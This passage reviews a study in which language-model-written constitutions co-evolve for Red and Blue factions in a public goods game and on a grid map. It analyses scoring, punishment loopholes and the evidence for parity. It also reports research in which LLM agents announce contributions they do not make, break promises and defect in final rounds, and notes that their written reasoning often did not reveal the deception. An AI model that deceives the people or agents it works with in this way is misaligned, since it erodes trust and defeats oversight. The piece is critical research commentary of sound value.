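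The published results don't establish this account, though it is plausible because punishing in this game requires little enough sacrifice to make it a workable deterrent to free-riding. Blue had a rule for punishing free-riders from the start, so the search could refine punishment without having to discover it. The study does not report how much either faction contributed in each generation or how often Blue punished, and it has no run in which agents cannot punish. Red's own score also rewards contributions, which could have led the search to make Red more generous even if Blue never punished anyone.

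The timing gives little evidence that the two constitutions evolved in response to each other. Red's big jump came six generations after Blue reached its plateau, and nothing in Blue's score around then suggests a new threat. Blue's rules could still have changed without affecting its score.

A simple experiment would be to play the final Red constitution against Blue agents that never punish. If Red's contributions collapsed over the 20 rounds, the threat of punishment was probably sustaining them. If Red kept contributing, its own rules would be enough.

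The game itself is not zero-sum, although Kumar and colleagues also describe the pressure between the factions that way. One faction can gain without the other losing, because every unit contributed adds half a unit to the group's wealth. Both factions in fact more than doubled their scores. When the researchers instead rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, Blue stayed near 0.2, so the shared pool alone does not produce the plateau at 0.78.

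### Other multipliers

Kumar and colleagues repeated the run with three other multipliers. The table's second and third columns follow from the rules of the game, under which a unit in the pool returns m/6 to each agent and therefore m/2 to a faction of three.

| Multiplier | Back to the giver, per unit | Back to the giver's faction, per unit | Generations | Final Blue | Final Red | Red's mean lead, last five generations |
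|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.782 | 0.797 | +0.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.777 | 0.782 | +0.005 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 30 | 0.785 | 0.767 | −0.018 |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 30 | 0.778 | 0.800 | −0.027 |

The run at 1.2 had completed 26 of its 30 generations when the researchers submitted the paper. Its scores had stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 for ten generations, so the remaining four would probably not have changed them much.

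The small differences between the factions mean little. At m = 3.0, Red finished 0.022 ahead in the last generation, but Blue led by an average of 0.027 over the last five.

The upper bound of the social dilemma is a multiplier equal to the number of players, which is six here, so the paper is wrong to describe 3.0 as near the bound. At 3.0, a giver still loses half of every unit it contributes in that round. The four runs therefore leave the range from 3 to 6 untested.

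The boundary of the dilemma can also be drawn by faction, because one revision to a constitution can change what all three members do. If all three contribute one unit more, the faction gets back m/2 for each unit. It loses money when m is below 2, breaks even at 2.0 and makes a 50 percent profit at 3.0. If each faction acts as one player, the dilemma exists when m is between 1 and 2. Two of the four runs are inside that range, one is on its edge and one is well outside.

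All four still ended at about the same scores. Kumar and colleagues read this as evidence that the outcome comes from the structure of the shared pool and does not depend on a finely chosen multiplier. It also suggests that the financial temptation to free-ride had little influence on where the search ended, as one would expect if the search was maximising something other than earnings.

The multiplier may have affected how fast Red improved. At 3.0, Red's score rose from 0.287 in the first generation to 0.727 in the fifth, compared with 0.398 in the fifth generation of the main run. The 0.287 is the highest first-generation score reported for Red in these runs, above 0.177 at 1.5 and 0.170 at 1.2, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as low and attribute it to heavy punishment. There was only one run per multiplier, so the faster climb could also be luck.

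### One run each, and no final rules

Every trajectory here is a single run, with each recorded score averaged over two games. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much independent runs vary. The public goods runs at four different multipliers partly make up for this, because they all finish near 0.78, whereas the best scores varied widely when Kumar and colleagues repeated their first search on one island. But the four runs share a model, a pair of starting constitutions and a scoring formula, any of which could explain the consistency. They also agree only on the end point, and nobody has repeated the main run to see whether Red again lags for 15 generations and then leaps.

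The larger gap is that the paper prints the starting constitutions of both factions but none of the evolved ones, although the other two studies print theirs. It lists "punishment-calibrated contribution" among the strategies that emerged from co-evolution in the public goods game, and it recommends the evolved Red constitutions as readable test cases for future cooperative rules. Without the evolved rules, readers cannot check that claim or use those test cases. Kumar and colleagues promise to release their code, configurations and initial constitutions upon publication, but do not mention the evolved ones. As of early December 2026, they appear to have published neither the code nor a revised version of the paper.

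## What the score rewards, and what that does to the parity result

Without the evolved rules, the factions' scores are the best evidence of how they behaved on the plateau. The scoring formula tightly limits what those scores can mean.

### A maximum of 0.8

The stability score keeps its weights from the first study, in which Kumar and colleagues tied each part to a goal from welfare economics: productivity (P) to total output, survival (V) to protecting the worst-off, and conflict (C) to harm done to others. Agents cannot die in the public goods game, so V is always 1 and both factions get 0.3 for it whatever they do. That leaves:

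S = 0.3 + 0.5 × P − 0.2 × C

P and C each lie between 0 and 1, so a faction can score from 0.1 to 0.8. The final scores in the main run, 0.777 for Blue and 0.782 for Red, are 97 and 98 percent of the maximum. To reach these scores, both factions needed productivity of at least 95 percent and a conflict rate of no more than 12 percent. In the run with a multiplier of 3.0, Red finished at 0.800, the maximum, so its conflict rate must have been zero to within rounding error.

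Two factions this close to the maximum score must also be close to each other. If both average at least 0.77, neither can lead by more than 0.03. Two searches that never interacted would also end in parity if each reached the maximum. The maximum also explains why Blue's score levelled off after generation 10, because at 0.782 Blue had less than 0.02 left to gain.

### Red loses points for following its own rules

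In the public goods game, the conflict term is the rate of free-riding within a faction, though Kumar and colleagues do not state how little an agent must contribute to count as a free-rider. Red's agents start with rules to contribute at most 15 percent, and nothing when others contribute a lot. Agents who obey these rules free-ride on each other as well as on Blue, which lowers Red's score by up to 0.2.

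This penalty must have been large at the start. A faction with no penalty scores at least 0.3, and Red's first recorded score was 0.177, so its free-riding rate must have been at least 62 percent and its productivity no higher than about 15 percent. By generation 20, Red scored 0.797, which requires a free-riding rate below 2 percent. Red therefore caught up with Blue by almost entirely giving up free-riding.

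There is some doubt about the label because Niranjani and colleagues also describe conflict in their public goods game as free-riding within a team, but their appendix defines it as the share of tokens spent on punishment. The appendix definition is unlikely to apply here, since Red would have had to spend most of its budget punishing its own members, and its starting rules contain nothing about punishment.

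### What "pool utilization" could mean

Productivity carries the most weight, and the two-faction study describes it only as "pool utilization". What follows is inference from the published scores.

P must be calculated separately for each faction rather than once for the whole pool. If both factions had the same P, their scores could differ by at most 0.2, the size of the penalty, but Blue led by 0.341 in generation 10.

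P may be the share of a faction's wealth that it contributes. A Red faction that gives 15 percent and takes the full penalty would then score 0.3 + 0.075 − 0.2 = 0.175, very close to the reported 0.177. That reported score is for Red's first revision, which may still have been close to the starting rules. Blue fits less well, because agents who gave 60 percent every round would score 0.6, and Blue's first score was 0.370. The gap could arise because Blue's agents must also punish free-riders and broadcast norms. If an agent gets one action per round, and a round without a contribution counts as free-riding, Blue would score 0.370 if its agents spent 46 percent of their turns on those other duties.

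The other possibility is that P is a faction's average wealth divided by what it would have had if everyone had contributed everything. Niranjani and colleagues use this kind of measure under the same name, "pool utilization". It would fit Kumar and colleagues' explanation that heavy punishment caused Red's low early score at a multiplier of 3.0. Punishment takes away wealth, so it lowers Red's score directly only if the score includes wealth.

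The generation 10 scores are hard to reconcile with the wealth measure. Blue's score implies productivity of at least 96 percent, and Red's at most 68 percent. Blue could reach 96 percent of the cooperative maximum only if nearly everyone contributed nearly everything, and then Red should be about as rich as Blue. Punishment could have made Red poorer, but destroying that much wealth would have cost each Blue agent more than 8 percent of the maximum. These scores are possible only if the program compared wealth with some lower benchmark and capped the result at 1.

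The contribution measure therefore looks more likely, though only the code would settle the question. The published scores from a rerun in which Red's sole aim was to lower Blue's score don't help identify the measure. Red's reported stability score there reached 0.823, which is above the maximum. All the values listed for Red are within about 0.01 of one minus Blue's score, so the column probably shows Red's fitness target by mistake.

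### Why four multipliers gave the same answer

Much of the similarity between the four multiplier runs comes from how the score is defined. Kumar and colleagues take that similarity as a sign that parity is "structural".

If P is the share of wealth contributed, the multiplier m does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the score only by changing how the agents behave. A faction that gives everything scores 0.8 whether the pool grows by 20 percent or triples.

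If P is wealth divided by the cooperative maximum, the multiplier m cancels out when everyone contributes everything, because actual and maximum wealth both scale with m. Niranjani and colleagues ran one rule list requiring full contribution at multipliers of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75. The scores were almost the same (0.470, 0.475 and 0.477), even though the pool grew by half at 1.5 and shrank by a quarter at 0.75.

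The multiplier m affects the wealth measure P when agents contribute less than the full amount. For a single round in which nobody contributes, P is 1/m, which is 0.83 when m is 1.2 and 0.33 when m is 3.0. The table shows how much Red's score changes when all three of its agents switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything for one round, assuming that nobody punishes anyone and that the switch lowers Red's free-riding rate from 1 to 0.

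| Multiplier | Red's gain or loss in money, per unit contributed | Change in score if P is the share contributed | Change in score if P is relative wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.40 | +0.70 | +0.03 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.70 | +0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| 3.0 | +0.50 | +0.70 | +0.28 |

The figures in the last column are minimums. When Blue contributes a lot, a free-riding Red can end up with more than the cooperative maximum, but P is capped at 1, so the extra money earns it no points.

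At multipliers of 1.2 and 1.5, contributing costs Red money but raises its score, even without punishment. This is true under either measure and whatever Blue does. Under the wealth measure, contributing raises the score at any multiplier above about 1.11, which covers all four runs. However, a small contribution might be enough to avoid being counted as a free-rider. If so, under the wealth measure, a Red faction at 1.2 or 1.5 would do better in a single round by giving only that much and keeping the rest.

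The last column would at least explain why Red climbed so much faster at a multiplier of 3.0 than at 1.5, since the reward for contributing grows with the multiplier.

### An arms race, or two factions reaching the top?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the plateau to the shared pool and conclude more generally that "the game's payoff structure determines what evolutionary pressure actually selects for". But the search selects constitutions by their scores, so payoffs affect selection only as far as the scores reflect them.

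The paper makes the same point about the grid map, where a faction's score includes nothing about its opponent, but it exempts the public goods game because that game has a shared pool. Whether the exemption is justified depends on the term the paper leaves undefined.

If P is the share contributed, the link between the factions' earnings does not affect their scores. Either faction would score 0.8 by contributing everything and never punishing, whatever the other did. The plateau would then be a trivial equilibrium, since neither faction's best rules would depend on the other's. Punishing would even lower Blue's score if it used up turns in which Blue could have contributed.

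If P is relative wealth, Blue can lower Red's score by punishing and raise it by contributing, so Red has a reason to respond to Blue. But Red has no reason to fight Blue, because it gains nothing by making Blue poorer, and a richer Blue has more to put into the pool.

Kumar and colleagues also set out a test for whether interests in the map run were opposed. If they were, the two scores should move in opposite directions and add up to a roughly constant total. The map run failed this test, with a correlation of +0.088 and totals between 1.09 and 1.31. The public goods run fails by more, with a correlation of about +0.8 and a total that rises from 0.55 to 1.59 across the ten generations with published scores. Two searches that are both improving will produce a positive correlation anyway, so this doesn't prove that the factions had no influence on each other. But the evidence used to deny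 that the map run was adversarial also applies to the public goods run.

The strongest counterargument is that Red took so long. Fifteen generations seems slow if Red only had to find "contribute everything", and Blue was near the maximum by the tenth. Red may have started further from full contribution, or the prompt for revising its rules, which the study doesn't print, may have instructed the model to keep the faction selfish. Red's jump of 0.179 in generation 16 is close to the full penalty of 0.2, as expected if a single revision raised its agents' contributions above the free-rider threshold. That explanation is a guess, and a change in Blue's punishment could have prompted the same revision.

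High contributions from a language model are not in themselves a sign that punishment is working, so the comparison with people doesn't settle whether it is. Fehr and Gächter report average contributions of 50 to 95 percent with punishment. If P is the share contributed and there is no penalty, those rates correspond to scores of 0.55 to 0.775, so both factions finished slightly above the human range. More importantly, people's contributions fall when they cannot punish, and a language model's may not. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through a ten-round game modelled on a human experiment. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, while the human players' declined. Those models are small and dated, and GPT-OSS-120B may behave differently.

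### What would settle it

Each faction's contribution rate in each generation would be the most useful figure to publish. If Red learned to give just enough to escape punishment, its contributions should track Blue's threshold for punishing. If the score was responsible, Red's contributions should rise towards 100 percent regardless of that threshold.

Comparing the factions' wealth would be a useful check. If Red were richer than Blue on the plateau, it would still be exploiting Blue. Equal wealth would suggest that both factions were contributing everything.

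Punishment counts are informative mainly for the generations before Red's jump, because there may have been almost no punishments by the end. If P is the share contributed and each agent gets one action per round, Blue's final score implies that it spent at most about two of its 60 turns on anything other than a full contribution. Low counts at that stage can't distinguish an effective threat of punishment from no threat at all. But in generations 10 to 15, Red was still holding back. If Blue rarely punished Red then, punishment can hardly have changed Red's rules.

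Niranjani and colleagues archived turn-by-turn logs of their games. If Kumar and colleagues did the same, they could calculate all three measurements from their logs without running new games.

Testing the evolved Red constitution against a Blue constitution it did not evolve with would require new games but no new search. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes two standard methods: playing each generation against opponents from earlier and later ones, and playing it against opponents evolved in a separate run. The four multiplier runs already provide separate opponents, so the Red constitution from the run at 1.5 could face the Blue constitution from the run at 2.0. In the Core War study, Kumar and colleagues found that programs evolved against a growing list of past winners did increasingly well against unfamiliar human-written programs.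 If Red's rules are adapted to one particular Blue constitution, Red's score should drop when the opponent changes. If they amount to "contribute everything", Red should score about 0.78 against any Blue constitution, including one that never punishes.

The system in *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves game-playing programs, builds this variety into the search by adding each new champion to the pool of opponents that later candidates must face. In the public goods game, a larger pool would help only if a faction's score depended on its opponent. If P is the share contributed, both factions would still have the same best answer.

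## How free-riding rules exploit cooperative ones

Kumar and colleagues print the two constitutions from which the public goods search started, but not the evolved rules. Comparing the two constitutions line by line shows how a free-rider can exploit a group that has a rule against free-riding.

| Priority | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contribute at least 60% each round | Contribute at most 15% |
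| 2 | Contribute less if the group average drops below 30% | Contribute nothing when others contribute a lot |
| 3 | Punish agents who contribute under 10% for two or more rounds | Occasionally contribute 20–30% to avoid punishment |
| 4 | Broadcast that you expect cooperation | Announce high contributions, make low ones |
| 5 | Match or exceed the group average | Cooperate early, defect after round 3 |

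Red's list is as ambiguous as Blue's. A strict 15 percent cap would rule out both the occasional 20–30 percent and the early cooperation, so Red could in practice follow any mixture of these rules.

### A round in which no safeguard triggers

Suppose every agent has 100 units, the multiplier is 1.5, and Blue contributes its minimum while Red contributes its maximum. As worked out earlier, each Blue agent ends the round with 96.25 units and each Red agent with 141.25, a lead of 45. The average contribution is 37.5 percent, so Blue has no reason to cut back, and each Red agent has contributed more than 10 percent, so Blue has nobody to punish.

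Red cannot trigger Blue's cutback rule alone. Even if all three Red agents gave nothing, the average would be exactly 30 percent, which is not below the threshold. But if agents take one action per round, a Blue agent that punishes contributes nothing that round, and the average falls to 27.5 percent even with Red at 15. Punishing can therefore trigger cutbacks by the other Blue agents. An agent that punishes two rounds in a row has also contributed under 10 percent in both, so under a literal reading of the rules, Blue should punish it too.

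A single round overstates how much Red gains from free-riding. If wealth carries over between rounds, as it appears to, whatever Red withholds early makes every later pool smaller. The table shows the same game over 20 rounds, assuming Blue always gives 60 percent and nobody punishes.

| What Red gives | Each Blue agent's final wealth | Each Red agent's final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 388 |
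| 15% throughout | 827 | 2,118 |
| 60% for three rounds, then 15% | 1,232 | 3,156 |
| 60% for 19 rounds, then 15% | 14,071 | 20,650 |
| 60% throughout | 19,005 | 19,005 |

Red finishes ahead of Blue whenever it holds back, but holding back throughout leaves it much poorer. A Red agent that gives 15 percent in every round ends with about a ninth of what it would have had by matching Blue. Giving nothing leaves it with even less, because Blue runs out of money and contributions to the pool stop. Red's starting rules put it ahead of Blue but earn it little. Of these five patterns, the best for Red is to cooperate until the last round. A search that rewarded Red's wealth would therefore have tended to favor higher contributions from Red, even against a Blue that never punished.

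### What a fine has to cost

Leaving later rounds aside, a Red agent that raises its contribution from 15 to 60 units puts in 45 more and gets back a quarter of that, 11.25. The change costs it 33.75, so a fine works as a deterrent only if it is larger. More generally:

fine × chance of receiving it > (1 − m/N) × units withheld before the fine arrives

Each unit of damage costs the punisher 0.3 units. The price of deterring one Red agent for one round therefore depends on the multiplier:

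| Multiplier | Smallest fine that cancels the gain | Cost to the punisher | Gain to each other agent if Red complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 36.00 | 10.80 | 9.00 |
| 1.5 | 33.75 | 10.13 | 11.25 |
| 2.0 | 30.00 | 9.00 | 15.00 |
| 3.0 | 22.50 | 6.75 | 22.50 |

At 1.5, a Blue agent that pays the whole fine comes out about one unit ahead if the Red agent complies for a single round. Another Blue agent that leaves the punishing to it gains the full 11.25. Each would therefore rather let another agent pay, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. At 1.2, the punisher loses money unless the Red agent complies for at least two rounds.

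A shared constitution can require all three Blue agents to punish, but Blue's starting rule doesn't specify how much to spend or which agents should spend it. An agent that spends one unit has obeyed the rule, but the roughly 3.3 units of damage it inflicts wouldn't make anyone change strategy. Three conscientious agents might each impose the full fine on the same target, together spending three times what was necessary.

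These sums also depend on Blue fining Red. Blue expects its own members to give 60 percent but fines only agents that give less than 10 percent. A Red agent that gives exactly 10 percent is never fined and saves 37.5 units compared with giving 60 percent.

### Thresholds and delays

The two-round condition lets agents contribute less without being punished. A Red agent that alternates between nothing and 20 percent never has two low rounds in a row, so it escapes punishment while giving 10 percent on average. Alternating between nothing and 10 percent would also work and would halve the average. If a rule punishes anyone who stays below a threshold T for k consecutive rounds, the lowest average contribution that avoids punishment is T/k, which an agent achieves by giving T once every k rounds and nothing in the others.

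Blue's wording also allows a stricter reading. If "two or more rounds" means two in total, the alternating agent qualifies for punishment after round 3, its second empty round.

Not every loophole is worth using. A Red agent that alternates between giving nothing and giving 20 percent has 176 units after two rounds. It would have 179 if it gave 15 percent each round, which is just as safe. If players received new tokens each round, as Fehr and Gächter's students did, the alternating agent would earn more than the steady one, because the tokens it withheld wouldn't reduce anyone's later contributions.

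Delay also raises the fine that Blue needs. An agent that gives nothing instead of 60 units saves 45 in the first round and at least another 45 in the second, before Blue may act. The fine must therefore exceed 90, which costs Blue at least 27.

Punishing any agent that gives less than 60 percent in a single round would close both gaps, but it would also punish cooperative agents for occasional mistakes. If an agent that means to cooperate accidentally gives too little in one round out of ten, a one-round test would flag it in 10 percent of rounds, whereas a test that requires two consecutive failures would flag it in about 1 percent. Judging agents by their average contribution over the last several rounds is a reasonable compromise, since an agent gains nothing by alternating between high and low contributions, and a single mistake has little effect.

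### Trusting announcements

Red's instruction to announce high contributions but make low ones doesn't exploit any obvious weakness in Blue's rules. The rules on cutting back, punishing and matching the average depend only on what agents contribute, so an agent that applied Blue's list mechanically could not be fooled by false announcements. But the players are language models that also read the messages, so the announcements could still mislead them.

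There is good evidence that such messages can work. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of Gemma-3-12B share an orchard for 30 rounds. Agents get a share of the apples for harvesting and nothing for cleaning, but pollution destroys the crop if they don't clean enough. The researchers instructed one agent to deceive and the other three not to take advantage of anyone.

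| Average payoff per round | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each of the other three | 2.14 | 1.38 |

In 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver had pledged to clean. The others could see from the record of past rounds that it kept harvesting, yet they cleaned more often when messages were allowed. They had no way to fine the deceiver or exclude it. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a partner can simply stop cooperating, the same kind of deception backfired, and in a simulation of long-run selection it died out. Blue can punish, so its situation is somewhere between these cases.

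A rule that ignores all messages also stops honest players from explaining accidents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma in which one action in ten was flipped at random. When agents could exchange messages, the chance that an ordinary payoff-maximising agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 percent. A sensible rule might allow an excuse once but judge repeated shortfalls by contributions alone.

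How much an announcement can be trusted also depends heavily on which model makes it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot public goods game with five tokens and a multiplier of 1.5. They assigned each model an announcement, showed it the other players' announcements, and asked how much it would actually contribute.

| Model | Announcements broken, across groups of three to five |
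|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42–49% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 21–36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% |

GPT-5's announcements seem to have made no difference to what it contributed, so the 83 percent probably doesn't measure how tempting each lie was. If announcements are spread evenly from zero to five tokens, a model that always contributes nothing will break five out of six. The prompt told the models to maximise their payout, and they had not chosen their own promises, so these rates may overstate how often they would break promises they had chosen. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Even so, a cooperative constitution that relies on announcements could work with one model and fail completely with another from the same developer.

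Reading an agent's reasoning may not expose the lie. Shi and colleagues found that for most broken promises, the model's written reasoning showed little or no sign that it had noticed breaking one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues could not tell planned lies from accidents by reading the deceiver's private reasoning. They could do so from the model's internal activations, although their comparison included only 25 accidents. Blue can't see the reasoning or the activations, so it has to judge by contributions.

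### When everybody knows the end

Punishment becomes less effective near the end of a game. Under Blue's two-round test, an agent that contributes nothing in rounds 19 and 20 qualifies for punishment only after the last round. A delay of k rounds therefore lets any agent that knows when the game will end defect safely in the last k rounds. Red's rule to defect after round 3 is a cruder version of this idea. It builds a good record and then exploits it, but leaves 17 rounds in which Blue could respond.

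Some models defect in the last round without a rule telling them to. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a set of games that included ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was 87 percent in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth and dropped to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 also became less cooperative over time but still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. An instruction to defect late would be redundant for Gemini 3 Pro, but for Opus it would have to overcome a fairly strong tendency to cooperate.

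When the end date is hidden, a free-rider can't identify a last round in which to defect without retaliation. Teo compared a public goods game of exactly ten rounds with one that had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens out of 20 when the end was uncertain. But at all except one sampling temperature, it did not cut its contribution in the last round of the fixed game, even when the prompt said the round was final. Its contributions seem to have depended on the description of the game as finite rather than on the current round.

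### A Red faction that only wants Blue to fail

The free-riding constitution exploits Blue for gain. Kumar and colleagues also ran the public goods game with a Red faction whose fitness target was one minus Blue's score, so that nothing Red achieved for itself counted. They gave this Red a different starting constitution:

- Never contribute.
- Punish only Blue cooperators.
- Avoid punishing free-riders.
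- Broadcast targets, so that Red agents can coordinate.
- Treat the public pool as the opponent's resource.

Blue's score ranged from 0.174 to 0.286 and averaged 0.198, compared with about 0.78 at the end of the main run. These figures cover 21 of the 30 generations. Broken code returned zeros in generations 2 to 10, so the run has no usable record of how the two sides first adapted to each other.

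The search did not make Red any better at this. Red's fitness was 0.822 in the first generation and 0.798 in the last, and the hostile rules near the start were about as effective as any the search found later. Blue's rules were presumably evolving too, since the run otherwise used the main configuration, but Blue never found a defence. Its score was 0.178 in the first generation and 0.202 in the thirtieth.

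Blue's score also reflects its own behaviour. Under the scoring formula, a score of 0.2 requires a free-riding rate of at least 50 percent, and even at a rate of 100 percent, productivity can be no higher than 20 percent. By the search's measure, Blue's own members were therefore free-riding at least half the time. Red had taken money from Blue, but by this measure Blue had also largely stopped cooperating.

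This could have happened in several ways. When Red contributes nothing, a single Blue agent that spends its turn punishing brings the group average down to 20 percent, which prompts the rest of Blue to contribute less. Blue agents may also have used many of their turns to punish Red, or Red may have left them with nothing to contribute. Each unit of damage takes 0.3 units to inflict, so three Red agents could destroy all of Blue's initial 300 units by spending 90 in total, and the published settings give no upper limit on punishment. Blue could have done this to Red at the same rate. Kumar and colleagues report only scores, not the counts of contributions and punishments needed to tell which explanation is right.

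They also don't show how well Red did, because the impossibly high scores listed for Red (up to 0.823) are probably its fitness target. If productivity is the share of wealth contributed, a faction that obeyed the instruction never to contribute would score about 0.1, which is lower than Blue's score.

### Punishing people for contributing

People also punish cooperators, and in some places they do so often. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target, almost the same ratio as in Kumar and colleagues' game. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

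Students punished free-riders to a broadly similar extent everywhere. Antisocial punishment varied far more, from almost none in Boston to the highest level in Muscat. So did the effect of allowing punishment:

| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
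| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment had no statistically significant effect on contributions. When punishment was available, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

The deterrence condition explains why. An agent deciding how much to give responds only to the difference between the fine for giving little and the fine for giving a lot. Suppose Blue fines low contributors 40 units, above the 33.75 needed. If Red fines high contributors just 7, the difference falls to 33 and free-riding pays again. Red spends 2.1 units to defeat a fine that cost Blue 12. The human data are consistent with this imbalance. In the regressions of Herrmann and colleagues, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with a fall in contributions roughly three to four times as large as the rise associated with an extra point of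 punishment against free-riders. These are correlations, so some of the difference may reflect groups that were uncooperative for other reasons.

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, reviewed several experiments and concluded that individual punishment usually brings little or no net gain, because it is costly and is sometimes aimed at the wrong people.

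Revenge is a likely motive. Across the 16 cities, students who had received more punishment in one round inflicted more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people wanted to come out ahead of the others. Spending one token to remove three from a cooperator improves the punisher's relative position, even though it makes both of them poorer. The hostile Red faction's target rewards this directly. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. This suggests that a punishment rule depends on a shared idea of who deserves punishment, but Blue and Red have opposite ideas by design.

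Language models can punish contributors without any such motive. Teo put Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through the same design. At three sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors. The punishment agents gave in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they had received in the round before, so revenge does not explain the pattern. Final contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it at every size. Teo warns that the targeting was unstable, and the program counted unreadable answers as no punishment. GPT-OSS-120B may choose its targets more sensibly without instructions on whom to punish, but the hostile Red constitution tells agents to punish cooperators.

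## Making the factions real opponents

In the public goods game, the hostile Red faction attacked Blue because its fitness target was Blue's failure. On the grid map, Kumar and colleagues first set the search to raise each faction's own score. Red started with orders to attack and steal but developed into a second productive team. The researchers then changed the target to the gap between the two scores and ran four experiments with it.

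### Two factions on one map

The map has 8 × 8 tiles instead of the 6 × 6 on which C* evolved. Game length and the odds of an attack or theft are unchanged, but the Overseer no longer removes anyone. Three Blue and three Red agents work on separate projects, and each faction needs 300 units of material, as much as the two teams previously needed combined. Agents cannot see which faction others belong to.

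Each faction has its own stability score, with the usual weights of 0.5 for productivity, 0.3 for survival and −0.2 for conflict. Productivity is now progress on the faction's own projects, survival is the share of its members still alive, and conflict is the rate at which its members attack each other. Attacks on the other faction carry no penalty. A faction that finishes both projects without losses or infighting scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is −0.2, because Kumar and colleagues stopped rounding negative scores up to zero so that the search could distinguish between bad constitutions.

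### A rival with no reason to fight

In a diagnostic run, Kumar and colleagues fixed Blue's rules at C* and gave Red the zero-sum list from their first study. They then searched for 30 generations for the constitution that gave Red the highest score. Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by generation 7 and then stayed between 0.49 and 0.60. Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73 throughout, and Red spent its time gathering materials for its own projects.

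This is the map run that failed Kumar and colleagues' test for opposed interests. The two scores had a correlation of +0.088, but with only 30 generations, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.28 to +0.43 could produce that result, so this figure alone cannot rule out mild rivalry.

The formula is better evidence, because nothing in Red's score refers to Blue. Red still has some indirect reasons to hurt Blue, since it could steal Blue's materials or kill Blue agents to get more of the map to itself. But a theft fails 60 percent of the time, so gathering is the better way to finish a project.

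The finding that separate scores produce two productive teams rests on one run, in which only Red was evolving. But Kumar and colleagues mention pilot runs with the same kind of scoring in which both factions collapsed towards zero within 15 generations. They call this paralysis and don't explain it.

### Scoring by the gap

The new fitness target is a faction's own score minus its opponent's. If Blue scores 0.70 and Red 0.50, Blue's fitness is +0.20 and Red's is −0.20. The two always add up to zero, so any gain for one faction is an equal loss for the other. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that the same subtraction turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one.

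OpenAI used the method earlier to train its bots for the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI subtracted the average of the enemy heroes' rewards from each hero's reward. Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, so the teams were already in conflict, and the subtraction made the rewards for gold and experience reflect that. On the map, both factions could finish their projects, so the subtraction creates the conflict there.

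Under the scoring formula, killing one of the three Blue agents lowers Blue's score by 0.1, so an attack with a 25 percent chance of success is worth 0.025 to Red on average, plus the value of whatever the victim would have built. Delivering one unit of material is worth about 0.0017. An attack is therefore worth about 15 deliveries under the new target, whereas it was worth almost nothing under the old one.

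Hidden identities remove most of that value because Red can't tell opponents from teammates. A Red agent that attacks at random chooses among three Blue agents and two of its own, so the average value of an attack falls from 0.025 to 0.005, even before subtracting the 0.1 penalty for killing a teammate.

### C* against an evolving attacker

The first experiment repeated the diagnostic run with the new target. Blue again kept C* for all 30 generations, while Red evolved from the zero-sum list. Each evaluation used two games. Red never took the lead, trailing by 0.27 on average and by 0.079 at its closest, in generation 10.

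Kumar and colleagues credit the specific instructions in C*, such as depositing needed materials immediately. They did not test Blue with any other constitution, so the run cannot show whether specific rules resist attack better than general ones. They also limit their claim to what 30 generations of this search could find.

That limit matters because the search found a poor opponent. In the diagnostic run, Red trailed by at most 0.24 from generation 7 on, and the typical gap was probably about 0.15, judging by the midpoints of the two ranges. Red mostly ignored Blue in that run, yet it trailed by less than the Red faction that the search rewarded for closing the gap. In the seven generations with published scores, the new target coincided with a Red score about 0.18 below the middle of its earlier range and a Blue score only about 0.05 below the middle of its own.

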